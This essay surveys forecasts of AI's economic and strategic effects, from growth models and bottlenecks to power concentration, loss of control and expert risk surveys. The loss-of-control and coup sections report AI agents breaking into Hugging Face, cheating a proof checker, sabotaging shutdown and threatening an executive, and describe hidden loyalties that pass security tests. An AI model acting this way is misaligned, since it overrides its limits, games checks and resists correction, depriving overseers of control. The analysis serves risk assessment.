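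Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The podcast was released days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman had argued in a 2025 essay that the singularity would be gentle, with each new ability soon seeming routine. A singularity defined this way has no clear start, and almost any advance could count as evidence for it.

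Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were working on a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The break-in was a serious security failure, but it is not evidence of an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would accelerate because AI was doing the research, and Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence against this, at least at that company.

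### Two forecasts from November 2026

On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. A week later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

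The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He has argued in earlier work that researchers and computing power depend on each other, so a sudden abundance of automated researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments. He also thinks AI still lacks abilities that many jobs require, and that developers will need much more computing power and data to provide them.

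Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is like mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts. A computer can also score many AI experiments, which supports Patel's comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the experts at this kind of work. But a large training run can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so a laboratory cannot test thousands of ideas at full scale. That supports Erdil's view, unless small experiments turn out to reliably predict the results of large ones.

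The two forecasts are also closer than their dates suggest. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two forecasters, still gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is very high for an event of that size.

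## The argument that AI will transform economic growth

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the car, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. AI could be another invention that only sustains this rate. But growth theory also allows for faster growth, because AI might replace workers altogether, which no earlier invention did.

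### How replacing labour changes growth

Economists often describe an economy with an equation like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. A is the level of ideas, which determines how much the economy can produce from the same capital and labour. The exponent α is about one-third, so doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

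New ideas come from research:

yearly increase in A = c × R × A^φ

R is research effort, c is a constant, and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets φ at −2, which means ideas get much harder to find. For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, research effort has to rise eightfold every time A doubles. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, ideas grow by about 1.3%. Income per person then grows by 2%, because better ideas also lead to more capital per worker. Steady growth therefore needs ever more researchers, who take decades to raise and train.

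If AI can do every job, companies can build AI workers as they build machines. Labour then becomes a kind of capital, and the first equation becomes Y = A × K. Doubling K now doubles output, and a larger economy can build more AI workers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy in which AI produces all goods and services while ideas grow at a fixed rate, g. Output then grows at a rate of g + s × A − δ, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose ideas grow by 1% a year, people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out, and each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year (A = 0.4). Growth is then 1 + 8 − 5 = 4%. After 70 years A has doubled, and growth is 1 + 16 − 5 = 12%. If AI also does the research, R grows with the economy, and output can become infinite in a finite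 time, much like software efficiency in the model of self-improving AI.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises productivity (A) by about 25%. In a fully automated economy, doubling all the capital, including the AI researchers, would therefore raise output about 2.5 times. Each doubling of output would take about a fifth less time than the last. If the first took 20 years, the next two would take 16 and 13, and output in the formula would reach infinity after about a century. By then, an economy that kept doubling every 20 years would have doubled five times.

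Growth could speed up sooner if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, which would double it about every 2.6 years. They calculate that an economy could reach this rate without any new ideas if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about that much, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain does ten times as many, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. But they expected chip prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in about eight years.

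This calculation assumes software as efficient as a brain and leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of so much demand on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the US labour force. They put the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century at about 50%.

### The bottleneck objection

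Tasks that AI cannot speed up limit economic growth just as they limit AI research. If such tasks take up one hour of a ten-hour working day and AI makes the rest instantaneous, a worker can get at most ten times as much done.

Something similar happens between industries. Suppose that with every hour of nursing, people always want goods that take one hour of factory work to make. If factories become ten times as productive, the pair takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and the economy produces 82% more. Nursing now takes up 91% of all working time, so a second tenfold improvement in factories adds only 9%. Fast-improving industries become a smaller part of the economy, and its growth increasingly depends on the slow ones. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

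The tenfold limit is exact only if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions. When σ is 0.5, a task that becomes 10% cheaper relative to another is used only about 5% more, relative to the other. The gain also depends on whether the workers and machines that AI frees can move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that none do, while Erdil and Besiroglu's assumes that all of them do and are just as productive there. The table shows how many times output rises if AI makes 90% of tasks, by cost, infinitely productive.

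| Elasticity (σ) | Nobody moves to the remaining tasks | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The first column is closer to the short run, because an accountant needs time to retrain as a plumber, and the second is closer to the long run. Even a hundredfold gain would not necessarily mean explosive growth if it took a century.

Partial automation has much smaller effects. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at the 0.3 they prefer. At 0.3, making cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the paper with Aghion, calls the tasks that are not automated "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that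 a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

Weak links can also be temporary. A scarce task becomes expensive, and Genewein and colleagues note that this increases the pressure to automate it. Jones and Tonetti include this process in a simulation of the US economy, with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

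| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In a May 2026 talk, Jones updated the growth figure for the faster case to 13%. Growth thus depends as much on how quickly machines improve as on the weak links. The slower case seems too slow for office work, since the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling several-fold a year, but it may be about right for construction or nursing. To estimate which tasks companies had automated in each past year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier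 and, mainly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

Long-run growth depends on whether AI can automate the last few tasks. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, such as comforting a confused patient, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, well below today's growth.

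### Why the estimates differ

The best-known low forecast comes from MIT economist Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expects companies to use AI profitably for about 5% of tasks within the decade, so the 0.71% total implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks.

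Anthropic's estimate, based on how people use Claude, is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between the two estimates to how much AI speeds up work. In both, AI can affect work accounting for 18–20% of wages, but laboratory experiments found that AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic's data imply 9 to 12 times.

The difference in speed explains only about a threefold gap, because someone who works 1.4 times as fast saves 29% of the time and someone who works ten times as fast saves 90%. Acemoglu's 5% of tasks is also only about a quarter of the work that AI could affect, because most of that work would not be profitable to automate within ten years. Together, the two differences produce a gap of about twelve times, which accounts for most of the disagreement.

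Both sets of figures have weaknesses. The experiments tested early chatbots, mostly on short tasks, so they don't measure what recent agents can do. Anthropic's data cover tasks that people chose to give Claude, which are probably the ones it does best. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* reports that Anthropic also relied on Claude to estimate how workers divide their time.

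Acemoglu expects AI to help mainly with "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Teaching teenagers or diagnosing a cough is harder to score, so AI has less to learn from. The economist Anton Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty and expects AI to gradually master harder ones. AI's recent record partly supports both views. It has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, but it has also improved at freelance projects that only people can judge.

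Other economists who add up savings task by task have reached higher totals than Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) includes more occupations and projects that generative AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates up to 0.9.

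In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, used one model to compare a wide range of assumptions.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Some office workers move to other occupations |
| Extreme | 32% higher, and growing by 15% a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

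In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. This raises GDP by 32%, whereas Jones and Tonetti find that infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises it by less than a fifth. The two papers share an author and model the same bottleneck, but Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, let displaced workers take other jobs, and let the economy add capital, all of which increase the gain.

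The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios, and its parent company benefits from high expectations of AI. But Korinek and colleagues assign the scenarios no probabilities and leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could make growth even faster. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers produced results close to those of the substantial scenario.

Laws can slow the adoption of AI even where it works. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to deal with medical device rules, liability and insurers' payment codes. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth for several decades, because anyone who broke with the restrictions would gain so much. They compare such regulation to Britain's attempt between the 1780s and 1840s to keep industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving the country, which failed because of smuggling.

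### A century of biology in ten years

Faster science could matter more to people than cheaper office work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He argued that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in these fields, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

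Clinical trials often take up more than a tenth of a project's length, so a single project cannot go ten times as fast unless its trials get shorter too. A whole field can speed up more than a single project because researchers can run many trials at once. They could test ten times as many drugs without shortening any trial, if they had enough patients and staff. Running trials at once doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. If each trial takes four years, only two rounds fit in a decade.

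Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to roughly a quarter. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year because they worked well, infections were common, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would be harder to test, even if it worked well, because symptoms may take many years to appear. Researchers could measure an early sign in the blood instead, but they would first have to show that changing it prevents the disease.

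AI has already shortened some laboratory work. AlphaFold can predict protein structures in hours, when determining them used to take months. In May 2026, though, AI Frontiers found that drug approvals were no faster and that patents per researcher had not risen noticeably. A tenfold increase in promising drug candidates within a decade seems plausible, but a tenfold increase in proven cures would also require large changes in how countries run and approve clinical trials.

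Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because much research involves physical work. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

Medical progress could be enormous yet barely show up in GDP, which counts what people pay for a treatment but not the years of life it gives them. Conversable Economist suggests that health may be where AI benefits people most, even if growth stays modest.

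### What the figures show so far

AI has not yet clearly accelerated economic growth. Princeton (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives reported little effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. Executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they achieved in that time, it would add only about 4% to their output in a 40-hour week.

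In September, Korinek and colleagues also described the effects on the labour market as muted. But this is weak evidence against rapid growth later, because almost all the differences between their three scenarios appear after 2027. Acemoglu's forecast would be hard to confirm in any single year, since productivity growth often changes by a percentage point for other reasons. Data centres also add to GDP while they are being built, whether or not the AI inside them turns out to be useful.

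AI Frontiers proposes three things to watch, including whether AI spreads through health care and other heavily regulated industries. Another is whether scientific output starts to grow with the amount of computing instead of the number of researchers, which would be a sign that AI had removed the human limit in the idea equation.

The third is wages. AI Frontiers argues that if copywriters' pay falls while skilled tradespeople keep their value, Acemoglu is right that AI does only easy tasks. But the same pattern appears in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI and everyone else earns 34% more. Because wages move in the same direction under both views, the size of the change is the better way to tell them apart, especially if total output per hour is rising several points faster than before.

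### Who gains if labour is no longer scarce

Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income. In the extreme scenario, this share falls to 45% by 2030. If national income without AI would have been 100, workers would have received 60 and the owners of capital 40. With AI, national income is 132. Workers as a group get about 59, slightly less than they would have had without AI, while owners get about 73, an increase of about 80%. Acemoglu forecasts far less growth, but he also expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

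The weak links that slow growth also protect wages. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, people can do an ever smaller share of tasks and still earn about two-thirds of national income, because those tasks are essential and scarce. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because their job involves much more than reading scans. Drivers are more exposed, since a self-driving car can do nearly all of their work.

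If AI could do everything, this protection would disappear. No employer would need to pay a person more than an AI would cost for the same work, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulation capital's share of income rises to 100%. Most people therefore lose their main source of income in the scenarios with the fastest growth. People might still pay extra for human musicians, athletes or carers, and owners of land and minerals would do well because AI cannot make more of either.

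In the extreme scenario, a government could make both workers and owners of capital 32% better off than without AI, the same gain as the economy as a whole, by transferring about 27% of capital income to workers. Rich countries already redistribute on a large scale, as Jones points out, but they raise much of the money by taxing wages, and capital can move abroad more easily than workers can.

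## Power, loss of control and permanent effects

Some effects of AI might be impossible to undo. One country or company might gain power over all the others, AI systems might escape human control, or rulers might use AI to make their regime permanent. By contrast, a government that dislikes how AI has divided income can change its taxes.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He argues that the first project to build a superintelligence could gain this advantage if progress became fast enough. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If AI ability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as its rival's. If self-improving AI shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead soon makes the leader's systems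 64 times as capable (2⁶).

The leader would probably begin with work that needs little more than software. It could break into rivals' computers, copy their research and quietly damage their training runs. It could also earn money by selling services, and design better drones or missile defences. Turning those designs into weapons would take factories and materials, so the cyberattacks would matter mainly because they gave the leader time to build them.

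The United States had a comparable lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not try to rule the world. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, Walker attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI. But the United States also lacked the means to do so. It had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948 and could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union.

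Slow manufacturing also gives rivals time to catch up. If a project is six months ahead and needs three years to build its weapons, its rivals will have equally capable AI for the last two and a half years. Leading AI companies are usually only months apart, so the leader would have to hold its rivals back or build much faster than any country does now.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to dominance through AI. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez that AI could give a country only limited dominance over rivals that kept a secure second strike. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Destroying a whole arsenal is very hard. If a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance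 of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can destroy many cities.

This calculation treats each submarine's fate as independent, but a new kind of sensor might reveal all ten at once. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. He writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state able to disable every other arsenal at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, because a country without comparable AI could not strengthen its arsenal fast enough.

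That may be true over decades. In the short run, the attacker would have to build the sensors and interceptors, trust them to work together the first time, and hide the effort from states that could respond by building more weapons or threatening to strike first. Deterrence also protects a country from destruction but not from losing its markets and influence.

It is therefore uncertain whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage. According to Clark's summary of RAND's September strategy paper, the technology may spread too widely for any single country to dictate terms. Frelinger and Mueller warn that states may start an all-out race merely because they believe the first to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

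### Seizing power inside a country

Taking over one state may be easier than dominating the world. Until now, anyone trying to take over a state has needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, according to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report argues that AI could remove this safeguard, including in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed nobody else. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later used, such as military robots that passed every security test. A few people might also keep the most capable AI to themselves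 and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design.

Armies still need people, so a fully automated coup is still some way off. Building secret loyalties into AI systems would take less hardware, but the plotters would have to hide them from colleagues and inspectors. AI could also make coups harder, since a military system that reliably refused illegal orders could not be bribed or frightened. Whether AI makes coups easier or harder depends largely on who writes the system's instructions and who else can check them.

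Competition between AI companies makes it hard for anyone to keep an ability exclusive for long. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, which discusses the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that the spread of such abilities creates a different danger, because a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment without needing overwhelming force.

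Expert forecasts give these worries some support. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian today. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same.

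Plotters might also lose control of their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust it to carry out the takeover and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

### Losing control of AI

When Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he added the condition that they could keep it under control, as Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The argument that they might fail has four premises:

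1. Developers will build agents that can carry out long plans in the real world.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Those agents will have reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. People will not be able to stop them.

The evidence is strongest for the first premise. Agents can already finish some week-long tasks, and companies are competing to make them more independent. However, nobody has to build AI this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. But customers want work done for them, and the premise holds if even one developer builds powerful agents.

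Evidence also supports the second premise. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding good results rather than writing the goals directly, so the model may learn a goal that earns the reward but isn't the one they wanted. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while working on a task, and other agents cheated by exploiting a bug in a proof checker.

A sceptic can reply that these are ordinary defects, which developers find and fix. For example, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where its predecessor often did. This is progress, but a test covers only the failures its designers thought of, and it is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

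The third premise relies on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek them. An agent told to increase a company's sales cannot do so after someone switches it off. In 2025 laboratory tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or threatened a fictional executive who planned to replace them.

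Researchers had designed those scenarios to tempt the models, which may also have been imitating stories about rebellious AI. The argument also applies mainly to ambitious, open-ended goals. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight by noon gains little from taking over a data centre. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers whether at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent thought only one trait, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not.

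The fourth premise has the least support. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause people to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. People also own the data centres and can use other AI systems to watch for trouble. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe. That would require governments to act on the warnings, and the break-in at Hugging Face has so far led to no binding limits.

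An AI could cause a catastrophe without achieving a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it could destroy both civilisation and itself, which would be as permanent as an AI dominating the world.

The argument needs all four premises, so its probability is the product of theirs, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Four premises at 90% give 66%, four at 50% give 6%, and four at 10% give 0.01%. Modest differences at each step can produce large differences in the total. The method can also mislead, because dividing an argument into more steps and assigning each a cautious probability can make its conclusion look improbable.

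### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse. Dictatorships have usually been easier to reverse, partly because dictators die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975 and chose the king who succeeded him, but the king helped turn the country into a democracy within a few years.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that AI could remove this source of change, since software does not age and its owner can copy it exactly. A ruler could leave behind an AI that enforced his wishes indefinitely, or a group of countries could build one to enforce a treaty that no later generation could amend.

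Copying can make information extremely durable. Suppose each copy of an AI's values has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being damaged in a given year. The owner keeps three copies in separate places and, once a year, replaces any copy that differs from the other two. The values can then change only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to be damaged, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million.

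AI could also make opposition much easier to detect. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff for 16 million people and still could not listen to everyone. Suppose an AI reads transcripts for 10 cents per million tokens. If a person says 16,000 words a day, or roughly 20,000 tokens, reading all of it would cost about 73 cents a year. Doing this for 100 million people would cost $73 million, roughly the price of one fighter jet. Microphones and transcription would cost extra, but a government would no longer need a large staff to listen.

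These methods protect a regime against forgetfulness and rebellion, but regimes also fall because they lose wars or ruin their economies. A government whose rules never changed might handle new problems badly. Perfect copies also do not settle how old rules apply to new situations, and an AI that learned enough to interpret the rules might gradually change them. A regime that lasted for thousands of years would probably need to be free of serious outside rivals, so the strongest form of lock-in depends on a decisive strategic advantage or a worldwide agreement.

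Locking in values that seem good could also be a mistake. For much of history, many societies accepted slavery, and if one of them had made its values permanent, nobody could have corrected them. MacAskill therefore wants to keep options open so that people can continue to improve their moral views.

### The weight of the far future

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that humanity had about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. He uses the term for extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including lock-in to a terrible regime. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's estimate.

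If humanity survives for another million years with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion more people will be born. A research programme that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected 100 million lives (100 trillion ÷ 1 million). By this calculation, it is a hundred times as valuable as a vaccine programme that is certain to save a million people.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity would last a million years. Thorstad points out that preventing one catastrophe achieves much less if another is likely to follow. If humanity still faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every year, it could expect to last only about 1,000 years. The research programme's expected benefit would then fall to 100,000 lives, a tenth of the vaccines' benefit. Ord answers that the present danger may be temporary and that humanity could become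 much safer after surviving it.

A more general objection is that a tiny probability of a vast benefit or harm can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to use secret powers to save 10³⁰ lives in return. If she thinks there is a one-in-10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is ten billion lives, but handing over the wallet would still be foolish. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. One solution is to ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

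Longtermists can reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive today is 400 million, so the case for caution holds even without counting future generations. This is a good answer about the size of the danger, but it doesn't justify any particular remedy. One donor or researcher may change the risk by only a tiny amount, and could even increase it, as the founders of safety-minded AI companies may have done by adding to the race.

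### What experts think the chances are

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median answers from AI experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

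If progress is rapid, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, from any cause, at 15%. The panel had 339 experts in November 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran what is still the largest survey to ask AI researchers directly about extinction. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean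 is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

About 47% of this group put the chance at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues asked another random group only about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely, but 51% of that group gave it at least a 10% chance. The difference could be random, but it suggests that people do not estimate these probabilities very carefully.

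Researchers have asked similar questions for more than a decade, including in a 2012–13 poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

| Year | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence is "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity | About one in three |
| 2016 | Its long-run effect is "extremely bad", such as human extinction | Median 5% |
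| 2019 | The same | Median 2% |
| 2022 | The same | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | The same | Median 5%, mean 9% |

People chosen for their forecasting records have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group behind the large surveys ran another in 2024, but the group had not published the results by October 2025.

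Surveys with a lower threshold for catastrophe produce much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. On average, the experts estimated that without further precautions there was an 18% chance of such harm from concentrated power and about a 17% chance from AI with the wrong goals. With practical safeguards, their estimates fell to 11% and 9%. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an event could count as catastrophic in this survey without threatening civilisation.

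O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use. These answers are compatible with the probability estimates, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud this year.

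Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 5% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey. Grace and colleagues checked their own survey for response bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

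Individual estimates range even more widely. Axios reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Klainerman. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

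*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed experts and found that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, which may help explain their disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the survey's results as showing two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people may fail to control. Learning more about safety may make researchers more worried, but worried researchers also have more reason to study it, so the survey cannot show which camp is right.

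## How AI compares with earlier technologies

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as calling AI "more profound than fire or electricity". In June 2026 an Anthropic co-founder called it "the most powerful technology ever built", according to a Reason headline (*Anthropic co-founder*, 2026). Such claims are hard to judge because a technology can be powerful in several ways. It can raise economic output, change who holds power, speed up invention, or affect whether humanity survives. The ratings below are rough judgments.

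| Technology | Output | Who holds power | Rate of invention | Human survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Very large but slow: it fed far more people, though most stayed poor | Very large: rulers could tax stored grain and feed armies | Large: it freed some people from finding food | Large benefit: the population grew enormously |
| Steam | Very large: it helped start lasting economic growth | Large: railways and steamships helped industrial states build empires | Moderate: it led to new machines | Small at first, though burning coal began to warm the climate |
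| Electricity | Very large: almost every industry uses it | Moderate: most countries could adopt it | Large: computers and modern laboratories need it | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very large: a few states can destroy any enemy | Small | Very large danger: a war could kill billions |
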